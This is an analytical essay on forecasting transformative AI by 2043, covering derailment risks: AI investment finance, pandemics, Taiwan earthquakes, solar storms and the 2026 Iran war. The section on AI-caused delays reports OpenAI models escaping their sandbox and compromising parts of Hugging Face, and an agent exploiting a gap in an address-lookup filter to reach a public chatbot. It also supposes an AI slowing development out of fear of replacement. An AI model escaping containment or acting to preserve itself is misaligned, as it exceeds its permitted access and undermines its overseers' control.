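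Leaving out events that speed up progress makes a much bigger difference. A critic suggested three: an international race like the one to the Moon, an expensive early AI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. If each had a 5% chance of bringing transformative AI before 2043 in a world that otherwise wouldn't have it by then, the total forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each, it would still be about 3%.

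The critic noted that it is harder to speed up a world that is decades behind than to delay one that is barely on schedule. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers. The same shock can either delay AI or speed it up. Another critic saw a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely, presumably because frightened governments would spend heavily on AI.

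### The 2100 estimate and the progress since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offered their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that their method isn't rigged to give tiny numbers. Moving the deadline from 2043 to 2100 gives factories almost 60 more years to expand, and an AI invented in 2070 would still have decades to learn. The chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemic and depression rises from 60% to 84%, despite far more time for disasters. A war in 2040 that set AI back 20 years would ruin a forecast for 2043 but not one for 2100. The higher estimate shows that their pessimism came mostly from the deadline. It doesn't answer the objection that success in one area can make up for failure in another, because a method can undercount paths to success and still give a high number when every step is likely.

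Several of the essay's technical estimates for 2043 now look much too low. In 2023, the essay cited AI's struggles with walking, driving and simulating a worm as evidence that necessary algorithms were missing. By November 2026, leading models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a working week, and AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic. Researchers have not shown that current methods extend to nearly all work, but given this progress, a 60% chance of having the necessary algorithms by 2043 seems low.

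How fast AI learns depends on the task. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI would need years of trial and error in the real world, as people do. In programming and mathematics, where software checks the answers, developers run huge numbers of attempts at once, and leading training runs have taken around two months. A chief executive's job is harder to learn quickly, because the results of a decision may take years to appear and parallel computing doesn't shorten that wait.

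The 16% for cost now looks the least accurate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and their central guess was that a human-level AI would need the same. An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, enough for only 3 to 34 such brains. Yet OpenAI runs far more than 34 AI agents at once, and they do a good deal of skilled work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for needs 10,000 times lower or higher than their central guess, and the evidence now favors the low end. At 10^16 operations a second, the bottom of that range, one AI worker would need about five H100s.

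The essay's doubts about money are also out of date. It describes $1 trillion for a set of power plants as far beyond any private investment ever made, but the big cloud companies are now on course to spend nearly that much in 2026 alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 95% odds of building enough power if AI needed about 10 gigawatts and 67% if it needed about 100. AI already uses tens of gigawatts, which is between those two cases.

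Robots are the main technical requirement that software progress has not overtaken. Some critics thought robots were unnecessary because an AI could hire people to do physical work. Sanders replied that if everyone still has to go to work, AI has not automated all jobs. That is fair under the contest's definition, but slow progress on robots would not necessarily delay the AI research and computer work that forecasters watch most closely.

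In the extreme case where every technical requirement except robots is certain to be met and the other 2043 estimates stay the same, the forecast becomes 0.60 × 0.38, or about 23%. Without any derailments, it would be 60%. Removing derailments therefore adds 37 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original forecast. War, pandemics, depression and regulation matter more to the forecast as the technical obstacles disappear. The increase is smaller if transformative AI now seems likely well before 2043, because a shock would then have to delay it by many years to push it past the deadline.

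### Delays that AI causes itself

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that human decisions derail transformative AI and a further 10% chance that AI itself does. In the second case, an early, expensive AI would warn people to slow down, or act to slow them itself, because it foresaw a catastrophe or feared being replaced by its successors. Both probabilities are guesses. The closest item in MIRI's list is people's reluctance to build machines more powerful than themselves, which two of the researchers it cites considered the most likely obstacle.

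AI did cause a delay in 2026, though not by giving advice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that during tests in July, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company temporarily slowed scaling, in part by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks.

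The pause did not prevent another escape. On September 20, an AI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which addresses a computer can look up, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with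 internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI lost no chips or staff in this pause, so the delay was at most the 11 days it lasted. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, 11 days is a tenth of a doubling, or about 7% of the horizon's length. Other companies could keep working, so the frontier probably lost less. Even if the August pause had stopped all of OpenAI's work, the two pauses together would have delayed it by 25 days.

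The pauses are also hard to place in the essay's categories. People decided to stop, but they did so because of what an AI had done, so the chance that people will choose to slow down depends partly on how AI behaves. Permanent safeguards could cause longer delays if they add time to the development of every model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several, including sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring of the models that staff use. If a more serious escape led governments to impose a pause on every developer, rivals could no longer continue advancing the frontier, and the delay could last as long as the pause.

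## A collapse of AI investment

A financial crash would cut off funding for AI but leave its chips and data centers intact. It could start with a general depression, which the 2023 essay gave a 5% chance of derailing AI, or with investors deciding that AI will earn less than they had hoped. The damage would depend on how much of the funding comes from outside investors, because a company that pays for construction with its own income can keep building when they leave.

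### How companies pay for the build-out

For most of the boom, the big cloud companies paid for data centers with cash from their existing businesses. J.P. Morgan describes cash flow as the main source of finance, unlike in earlier infrastructure booms. But in late 2025, the bank MUFG expected these companies' cash to cover only about half of the world's data center spending from 2025 to 2028 (*Financing the AI Supercycle*, 2025).

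| Source of money, 2025–2028 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $1.4 trillion | 48% |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds) | $800 billion | 28% |
| Other capital | $350 billion | 12% |
| Corporate debt | $200 billion | 7% |
| Securitized credit (debt backed by pooled assets, such as data center leases) | $150 billion | 5% |

Companies have since borrowed much more than the $200 billion of corporate debt that the table allows for over four years. The Bank of England estimated in November that hyperscalers would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Alphabet also raised just under $85 billion by selling shares in the second quarter.

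They need this money because their free cash flow, the cash left over after capital expenditure, has been shrinking. S&P Global Ratings doesn't expect it to recover until 2029. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, S&P analysts expected the recovery to begin in 2027 or 2028.

Some of the commitments don't appear as debt. For example, a separate company can borrow to build a data center, while the hyperscaler promises to rent it or guarantees part of its value. EconoTimes reports in *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) that the Bank estimates total debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities at slightly more than $4 trillion, or about five years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Moody's warns in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic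 risk* (2026) that the accounting rules for leases require a lot of judgment about the future.

Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in AI developers, which then buy their products. ABF Journal describes such links among OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, and warns that they may create artificial demand. If a developer ran into trouble, its supplier would lose sales and the value of its stake.

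Even so, S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the AI build-out isn't yet financed in the way that made the dot-com boom fragile. The rating agency KBRA reports that six of the seven big AI companies it follows keep their leverage, including leases, below 1.5 times, although their growing commitments leave them less room to borrow later.

### How much the build-out has to earn

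In September 2026, Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman Sachs estimated in a note to clients that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next few years to break even. The five were on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, and Goldman forecast that they would spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. The note became public through press reports such as 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026), from China, and البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates.

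A second Goldman team, under Eric Sheridan, published a calculation that shows where a number like this comes from. According to 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, it starts with the $1.73 trillion that six companies (the same five plus SpaceX) will spend in 2026 and 2027. About $1,210 billion goes on chips, servers and networks, which the team assumes will last 5 years. The other $518 billion goes on land and buildings, with an assumed life of 15 years. So

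yearly depreciation = $1,210 billion / 5 + $518 billion / 15 ≈ $276 billion

Running costs add roughly $34 billion a year, so the companies need about $310 billion a year to break even, which is very close to Hammond's figure. To earn a 15% return, they need about $474 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over 2028–2030.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they lasted three years instead of five, depreciation would rise to about $438 billion a year, and the same return would require about $640 billion in revenue. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds the evidence on chip lifetimes mixed. Shortages are keeping old chips in demand, but better new ones could make them obsolete sooner.

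Users have to spend more than the cloud companies receive, because the businesses in between have their own costs and want a profit. Hammond's team thinks users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), the investor David Cahn puts the requirement at $1.5 trillion, up from $200 billion in 2023. As Roger Montgomery explains, Cahn doubles the spending on chips to cover the rest of the data center, then doubles it again to give the sellers a margin. Each dollar spent on chips therefore has to bring in four dollars of sales. Cahn's figure isn't directly comparable with a yearly one, because those sales can come over the whole life of the chips.

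OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August was about a third of the break-even figure. The comparison is rough because the hyperscalers receive only part of that revenue and also have other AI customers. But the hyperscalers' order books are more favorable. By mid-2026, customers had committed to $1.69 trillion of future purchases from Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud businesses, 152% more than a year before. To earn a 15% return, these three companies need revenue equal to about 59% of those commitments.

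However, a considerable share of these orders comes from a few AI laboratories, which can pay only if investors keep funding them. In a crash, the cloud companies could lose orders just when they needed them most.

### What would fail first

If lenders became nervous, they would probably stop lending to the weakest borrowers first. These are mostly data center developers and small cloud companies, which often have no other business. CreditSights' *From Grid to GPU* notes that they raise money through private credit and high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is riskier. In the first half of 2026, AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield borrowing, excluding refinancing.

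Private credit already shows signs of strain. Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and other large fund managers have limited how much investors can withdraw, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Funds that are short of cash for their own investors have little to lend to new data centers.

AI laboratories would be hit next, because they spend far more than they earn. CreditSights saw a risk of credit downgrades at two of the hyperscalers, Oracle and Meta. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could hold out longest because they have income from other businesses.

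Higher interest rates alone wouldn't stop these three. The Bank of England has modeled a crash that begins with disappointment about AI's profits. In its scenario, US shares fall 45% over six quarters, and companies pay an extra 3.5 percentage points to borrow. On $305 billion of bonds, the extra interest would be about $11 billion a year, little more than 1% of what the five companies spend on capital investment.

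Shareholders may matter more. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, and the company spent about $28 billion on capital investment in 2023, after planning to spend as much as $39 billion. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports that the Bank of England found in November that share prices had recently fallen again over doubts about AI companies, but were still expensive by some measures.

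Capital expenditure at the five companies in Hammond's note now exceeds their operating cash flow. If they stopped raising outside money but invested all of their operating cash flow, they would spend somewhat less than $800 billion a year. That is at least a third below Goldman's forecast for 2027, though not far below the 2026 level. For the whole industry, the MUFG table suggests that losing all outside funding would cut spending by about half. Managers might cut spending further to build up cash.

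### Cancelled orders and halted factories

Companies would first cancel data centers that they hadn't started building. KBRA points out that some commitments are much easier to cancel than others. Companies would still open nearly finished sites, because they would have already paid for most of the work and could earn something only by opening them. Installed compute would therefore keep growing for some months after the crash, perhaps for more than a year.

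Chipmakers would stop expanding as their orders fell. Memory makers have done this before. SK Hynix, one of the largest, announced in 2022 that it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half. Because a new fab takes years to build, a halt in 2027 could still limit chip supply in 2029 or 2030, long after investors had returned.

Lower prices would partly make up for smaller budgets. Nesov estimates that thinner profit margins could cut the price of a training system by up to 60%. If prices halved, a developer with half the money could buy as many chips as before. But chipmakers would then earn less from each chip and have even less reason to build factories.

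### How long existing chips could support frontier training

The chips already in data centers would almost certainly keep running, even if their owners went bankrupt. The Sheridan team calculates that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $42 billion to build and $0.84 billion a year to run, and that its owner needs about $11.6 billion a year in revenue for a 15% return. Once the capacity is built, running it is better than switching it off as long as it brings in more than $0.84 billion a year. Rental prices could fall by more than 90% from the level that gives a 15% return and still cover that running cost.

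If a cloud company went bankrupt, its creditors would sell its chips at a price low enough for the buyer to run them at a profit. Similarly, a hyperscaler might take over a laboratory that owed it money, along with the laboratory's models and staff. If two laboratories merged, the combined company might have more chips for a single training run than either had before, but fewer separate teams would be trying different ideas.

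How much longer existing chips will run depends on their age. When installed compute has been growing 2.3-fold a year, most of it is new. If chips work for five years and all deliveries stop, 93% of the compute is still running after two years, 82% after three and 57% after four. If chips last only three years, 62% is still running after two years and none after three.

Even with no new chips, training runs could keep growing for a while. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used half of them for three and a half months, at 40% of their top speed for lower-precision arithmetic, it could train a model with about 6 × 10^27 operations. That is nearly five times Nesov's guess for the largest run of 2026, and training runs have recently taken about a year to grow that much. OpenAI has added chips since, so it could probably do an even larger run.

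After that, training runs would stop growing, but frontier training could continue at about the same size for roughly three years if chips last five years. Whoever owned the chips could easily pay for this. Using Goldman's figures for running costs, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $1.6 billion a year to run. Salaries and data would cost more, but revenue from existing models could cover much of that.

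### AI winters, fiber and the Depression

Funding for AI has collapsed before. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that led the British government to end support for AI research at most universities. The following year, the US defense research agency DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth about $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1987, the roughly half-billion-dollar market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built for AI programs, collapsed within about a year. Researchers call the lean years after each collapse an AI winter.

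Researchers still produced some important ideas when funding was low, including the LSTM in 1997. Computers also kept getting faster, because offices and households were buying them for other purposes. When AI funding recovered, researchers had far better hardware than before, and AI budgets had paid for very little of it.

A crash now would slow chip progress more than the one in the 1970s did, because the hyperscalers' AI spending pays for much of the new chip production. Demand for phones and ordinary servers would still support some progress in manufacturing, but probably not the yearly improvements in AI chips that developers now expect. However, more than a billion people now use AI, which had almost no customers in the 1970s.

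The telecom crash is closer in scale. Companies invested more than $800 billion in infrastructure and had laid 39 million miles of fiber-optic cable by 2001, according to Visual Capitalist (2025). The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US stock index, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which owned an international fiber network, listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million.

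The fiber stayed in the ground, and internet traffic kept growing through the crash. Later companies could offer video and cloud services cheaply because earlier investors had already taken the loss on the cables. Engineers could also increase a cable's capacity by putting better equipment at each end.

AI chips don't improve with age in this way. If price-performance keeps rising 49% a year, a dollar will buy about seven times as much computing power after five years, so the old chips will be worth little even if they still work. The better comparison is with the buildings and land, which make up about 30% of Goldman's total, and with the connections to the power grid. A company that bought these cheaply after a crash could fill them with new chips much faster than it could build a new site.

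The Great Depression is the worst case on record, and its effect on invention depends on the measure. Patent applications fell steeply, as the 2023 essay noted, but the number of research scientists and engineers at American manufacturers rose from about 6,000 in 1927 to 11,000 in 1933 and 28,000 in 1940. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century because productivity grew so quickly.

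One plausible reading is that in the 1930s independent inventors lost their funding while large companies with cash kept their laboratories open. If AI followed the same pattern, start-ups would suffer far more than Google. But frontier AI needs much more money than those laboratories did, so keeping the researchers employed would not be enough to maintain the pace of progress.

### A sharp slowdown or a modest one

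The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau before 2030, but also that it will continue at today's rate or accelerate dramatically. The report gives shortages of data or energy as examples of what might slow it. Like an energy shortage, an investment crash would limit how much compute developers can add.

Suppose chip spending falls to half its old level for two years, while chips improve 1.4-fold a year, and then the old growth resumes. Installed compute would grow about 1.95-fold over the two years, instead of 5.3-fold, and would end up about 14 months behind the old trend. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would be only about six months behind. If spending merely stayed flat for the two years, installed compute would be nine months behind and effective compute four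 months behind.

A severe crash might delay AI progress by between six months and a little over a year. Progress would slow sharply during the crash, but for much less time than "AI winter" suggests. The delay would be much longer only if growth stayed weak afterwards, because investors had lost too much to try again or chipmakers refused to build new fabs without guaranteed orders.

Some forecasters doubt that spending would fall that far. In Goldman Sachs's downside scenario, data centers are still about 80% full at the end of the decade. The bank also forecasts that use of tokens, the units of text that models process, will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030 while the cost of computing falls. It expects good returns on AI investment over the next 18 months, according to 钛媒体's *AI算力投资年化ROIC达15%？*. If it is wrong about demand, its downside scenario could be too mild.

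Governments might also step in, since many see AI as a matter of national security. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, for $8.9 billion. Replacing half of the five companies' 2026 capital expenditure would take $400 billion a year, about 45 times the Intel investment. A government could plausibly rescue one laboratory or keep a chip factory open, but taking over the whole build-out seems much less plausible.

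Goldman expects the five companies' capital expenditure to grow 54% in 2027 but only 12% in 2028, even without a crash. A spending freeze in 2028 would therefore remove much less growth than one in 2027.

A crash might also result from slower progress. If new models disappointed users, revenue would fall short and investors would leave, but AI progress would have slowed before the money ran out. Attributing the whole slowdown to the crash would then overstate the crash's effect. The delays above apply better to a crash that starts elsewhere, such as in a banking crisis or a sudden rise in interest rates, while the models are still improving.

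## Pandemics, earthquakes and solar storms

A natural disaster can close factories and kill people even when investors are eager to spend. COVID-19 is the best recent test of how such a disaster affects AI progress. It killed millions of people, shut borders and helped cause a severe chip shortage, but AI training runs kept growing throughout.

### The chip shortage of 2020–2023

In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected sales to collapse and cancelled many of their chip orders. Sales recovered within months, but by then chipmakers had given the capacity to makers of laptops, games consoles and other things that people stuck at home were buying, and the carmakers had to wait behind them.

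More than 150 companies answered the U.S. Department of Commerce's questions about the chip shortage. According to the department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, median demand for the chips that buyers asked about was up to 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' worth to less than five. With so little in reserve, a factory in the United States might have to stop work if a chip plant overseas closed for two or three weeks, and COVID-19 closed many plants in 2021. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars that year than expected, and some analysts cited by the department estimated that this cost them more than $210 billion in revenue.

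Chipmakers were already running their fabs at over 90% of capacity, so they could make few extra chips. They raised their capital expenditure to nearly $150 billion in 2021, from a previous record of $115 billion, but the machines for new production lines were also scarce. By 2022, the wait for some of them had reached 24 to 30 months. The shortage faded in 2023, partly because people were buying fewer phones and computers.

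Luckily for AI developers, the worst chip shortages were in older types, such as the simple processors that control a car's windows or brakes. Chipmakers produce these with processes labelled 40 to 250 nanometers, while Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, used a much newer 7-nanometer process. The shortages still affected AI servers somewhat, because they also contain cheap power-management chips of the older kind.

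### Why AI kept growing

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022. Training compute therefore grew more than sixfold a year, slightly faster than the long-run trend. Two models from one company are weak evidence, but spending also rose. Nvidia's yearly sales to data centers grew from about $3 billion just before the pandemic to $15 billion three years later, partly because it bought another company. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, though much of Amazon's went to warehouses.

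AI researchers could do nearly all of their work from home during the COVID-19 pandemic because they already used their chips remotely. Offices, schools and shops moved online, so cloud companies earned more and bought more servers. The US Federal Reserve also cut interest rates almost to zero in March 2020 and kept them there for two years, which made investors keener on technology companies that might not earn profits for a long time.

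AI projects were also still small. The supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020 had about 10,000 AI chips, and chipmakers could fill an order of that size even during a shortage. AI progress might have been faster without the pandemic, but low interest rates and the extra demand for computing may well have outweighed the disruption. There is no good evidence for a delay of even a few months.

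A repeat would affect AI more directly, because AI companies now buy such a large share of the world's memory and most advanced chips. But in a general shortage they could outbid makers of phones and cars, so they would probably face higher prices before they ran short of chips.

### A far deadlier pandemic

The 1918 flu killed several times as large a share of humanity as COVID-19 did, and many of its victims were young adults. The rates in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 forecast imply a five-year chance of about 5% for another natural pandemic that deadly and less than 1% for an engineered one.

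Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes about much worse pandemics. The median answer was a 5% chance that a single natural pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 10% chance that an engineered one would. People who attend such a conference may worry about catastrophes more than most. The estimate for engineered pandemics is also largely guesswork, because none has ever killed millions, whereas natural pandemics have a historical record.

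Deaths among AI researchers would matter less than one might expect, because laboratories hire quickly. A laboratory whose staff normally grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, would return to its old size in about a week after losing 1% of its people, and in less than three months after losing 10%. New employees would take longer to learn what the dead had known, though AI agents could now take over some of the work.

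The greater danger is losing access to small groups of specialists who must work on site. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and its engineers travel to customers' factories to install them. Closed borders would delay new production lines within weeks. Existing lines could keep running until they needed a repair or part that nobody could provide.

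Fabs also need technicians on site around the clock and steady deliveries of gases and chemicals. COVID-19 did not keep enough technicians away to stop the industry, as the high output of 2021 shows. A disease that killed one in ten of the people it infected might stop it, because healthy workers would refuse to come in.

Power plants and grid control rooms also depend on trained operators. In 2020, New York's grid operator had volunteers from its control rooms live on site to avoid infection. This worked for a few dozen people over a few weeks. If a deadlier disease left too few trained operators, blackouts would idle data centers even if their chips still worked.

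If fear and illness closed every advanced fab for six months but the power stayed on, AI progress would be delayed by three or four months. This is based on the earlier illustration, in which a year without new chips delayed progress by about seven months if algorithms kept improving. A financial panic at the same time could make the delay longer. But the deadliest wave of the 1918 flu lasted only a few months, and in 2020 drug companies had vaccines ready within a year. The evidence suggests that a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would delay progress by months.

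A pandemic that killed a billion people could plausibly delay AI by years. Chipmaking depends on thousands of suppliers, and some of them would no longer have enough staff to operate. No modern economy has experienced a pandemic on that scale, so any precise estimate of the delay would be a guess.

### The Taiwan earthquake of April 2024

Earthquakes shake chip factories much more often. On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit Taiwan, where TSMC has its main fabs. It was the island's strongest in 25 years. More than 70% of TSMC's production machines were working again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The buildings and the most advanced lithography machines were undamaged, and the power stayed on. TSMC scrapped some wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes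 chips, but expected to make up most of the lost output within the quarter. In its annual report, it reported a loss of about NT$3 billion, or roughly $92 million, after insurance.

Memory makers lost more wafers. The American company Micron had to scrap over 60% of the wafers in process at its Taoyuan site, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan DRAM manufacturers gradually resume production*. TrendForce's *Micron Expects 4-6% Quarterly DRAM Supply Impact Post Taiwan Earthquake* (2024) reports that Micron expected to lose 4–6% of its quarterly supply of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. The estimated loss for the whole industry was below 1%.

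An earlier earthquake, in September 1999, did more harm by cutting off electricity. TSMC's fabs in the northern city of Hsinchu withstood the shaking, but on day 3 they were getting only a quarter of their usual power. Semiconductor Digest reports that full power returned on day 5, when output was at 20% of normal. By day 8, output was at 90%.

An earthquake's distance from the fabs can matter more than its magnitude. The January 2025 earthquake had a magnitude of only 6.4 and released about a sixteenth of the energy of the 2024 earthquake. Yet TSMC (2025) estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion, nearly twice as much as in 2024. Another fairly weak earthquake, in 2016, struck near the company's fabs in Tainan, in the south. One fab there delivered its wafers 10 to 50 days late, and about 100,000 of them slipped into the next quarter, according to TSMC (2016). The company's fabs in other cities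 were unaffected.

Two recent earthquakes fit the same pattern. After a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Taiwan's northeast coast in December 2025, suppliers expected TSMC to be close to full output within two days, according to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025). In July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake shook TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, and reached the top of Japan's intensity scale in nearby towns (Chen, *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto*, 2026). The fab was back to normal a week later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). Sony's chip plant in the same town was only beginning to restart by then and was expected to need until mid-August, according to Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility* (2026).

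### A direct hit on Tainan

None of these was a very strong earthquake right next to TSMC's most important fabs. Tainan had 58% of Taiwan's capacity for advanced processors in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake Expected to Have a Short-Term Impact*. In one version of the model in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment for Taiwan*, Tainan also has the highest hazard of the large cities for peak ground acceleration, a measure of how violently the ground shakes.

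In *What if an earthquake in Taiwan*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter estimated how long an earthquake might interrupt TSMC's chip production. If an earthquake like the one in 2016 hit one of TSMC's three main areas, a third of its production would be delayed by up to 50 days. If every wafer in process were lost, the delay would be about 100 days, the usual guess for how long an advanced wafer takes to make. If the fabs were destroyed, the delay would be about three years, the time it takes to build new ones.

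The commenter's figure of one third is too low for advanced chips if Tainan makes 58% of them. If Tainan lost 100 days of production, installed AI compute would fall about two months behind schedule. Effective compute would fall less than one month behind, because algorithms would still be improving threefold a year.

The three-year case is more serious. Installed compute normally grows 2.3-fold a year, or about 12-fold over three years. With 58% of new chips missing throughout, it would grow only 5.7-fold and end up 11 months behind. Effective compute would be about five months behind. This assumes that the surviving fabs keep expanding on schedule and that AI gets its usual share of their output. Rebuilding the Tainan fabs would take machines needed for that expansion, which would lengthen the delay. AI companies could shorten it by buying capacity that now makes chips for phones.

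An earthquake that destroyed all of Tainan's advanced fabs would be far outside past experience. Even the magnitude 9 earthquake in Japan in 2011 stopped production at Renesas's large chip plant in Naka for only about three months. Past earthquakes suggest that most would cause a delay of days or weeks, and a very bad one a delay of some months. A delay of years would require something else to prevent rebuilding.

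### How a solar storm damages the grid

A solar storm disrupts the electricity supply but doesn't destroy fabs. The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetized gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits the Earth, it makes the planet's magnetic field fluctuate, which drives electric currents through the ground. These currents enter power lines through the grounded connections of large transformers, which raise and lower the voltage on the grid.

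These transformers work with alternating current, which changes direction 100 or 120 times a second, but the current from a solar storm can flow the same way for minutes. It magnetizes a transformer's iron core so strongly in one direction that, for part of every cycle, the core can't hold any more magnetism. The magnetic field then spills into the surrounding steel and heats it. Enough heat breaks down the insulation and may damage the transformer beyond repair.

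A solar storm can also destabilize the grid's voltage and make safety equipment disconnect the lines before anything burns out. This happened in Quebec in 1989, during a storm that Power Magazine describes as far smaller than the 1859 Carrington Event, the usual benchmark for a severe storm. Most customers had power again within about nine hours. The length of a blackout therefore depends mainly on how many transformers fail and how many spares there are.

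Forecasters disagree widely about how much a severe solar storm would disrupt power. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated in 2013 that a storm like the one in 1859 would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years. New transformers would take at least five months to arrive. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (2024) is much less alarming. It models the heat in one vulnerable part of the transformer and finds that about 1% of people in Europe and North America would lose power for months or years, even in a once-in-10,000-year storm.

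The Lloyd's figure is 6–13% of the US population at the time, from a storm that comes perhaps once in 100 to 200 years. Lloyd's therefore estimated several times as much damage as the newer model, from a far more common storm. The newer model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that utilities have spares for a third of their transformers and covers only failures from overheating. If a Carrington-size storm comes once in 100 to 200 years, the chance of one in the next five years is about 2.5–5%.

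### What a long blackout would do to data centers

The chips would almost certainly survive a solar storm, which doesn't produce the sudden pulse that can damage electronics when a nuclear weapon explodes high above the Earth. Data centers have backup generators, but usually only enough diesel on site for a day or two. In a blackout that covered several states, they would compete with hospitals and water companies for more. Some AI sites have their own gas turbines and could run for as long as the gas kept flowing.

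If a solar storm cut off power to 13% of AI compute, matching the highest share of people in Lloyd's estimate, normal growth elsewhere would replace it in about two months. The share could be higher because data centers are clustered. Northern Virginia has more of them than anywhere else in the world, and Lloyd's judged that storms could do significant damage along the Atlantic coast. If a third of compute were lost, replacing it would take about six months. But the lost compute would come back as soon as power returned, and developers could meanwhile move their most important work to other regions.

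A shortage of transformers could outlast the blackout and delay new data centers, which also need large transformers. The United States has about 2,500 large transformers, while manufacturers worldwide build only about 500 a year and customers already wait up to two years, according to Power Magazine. If a storm destroyed a tenth of the American transformers, replacing them would take six months of world production, and governments would surely put homes and hospitals ahead of AI.

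If no new data centers could open for a year, progress would fall about seven months behind, according to the same illustrative calculation as for the pandemic. This is pessimistic because most of the world's sites would still have power and some companies would already have their transformers. A Carrington-size storm would therefore probably delay progress by weeks or months. A delay of more than a year would require transformer losses near the worst published estimates, in the regions where most AI data centers are.

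## The 2026 Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war that the United States and Israel have been fighting with Iran since February 2026 is the closest thing yet to a real test of how war affects the AI build-out. A war can cut off fuel and materials even if it damages no AI chips. For much of this war, few ships have passed through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil and liquefied natural gas. Gas helps to power chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the Gulf also exports helium, which chipmakers need.

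### Nine months of disruption

The war began on February 28, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump predicted four to five weeks of fighting, according to ABC News' *US marks 6 months of war with Iran* (2026). Iran attacked American bases across the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz to commercial traffic. By March 3, an Iranian naval commander was claiming full control of the strait, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

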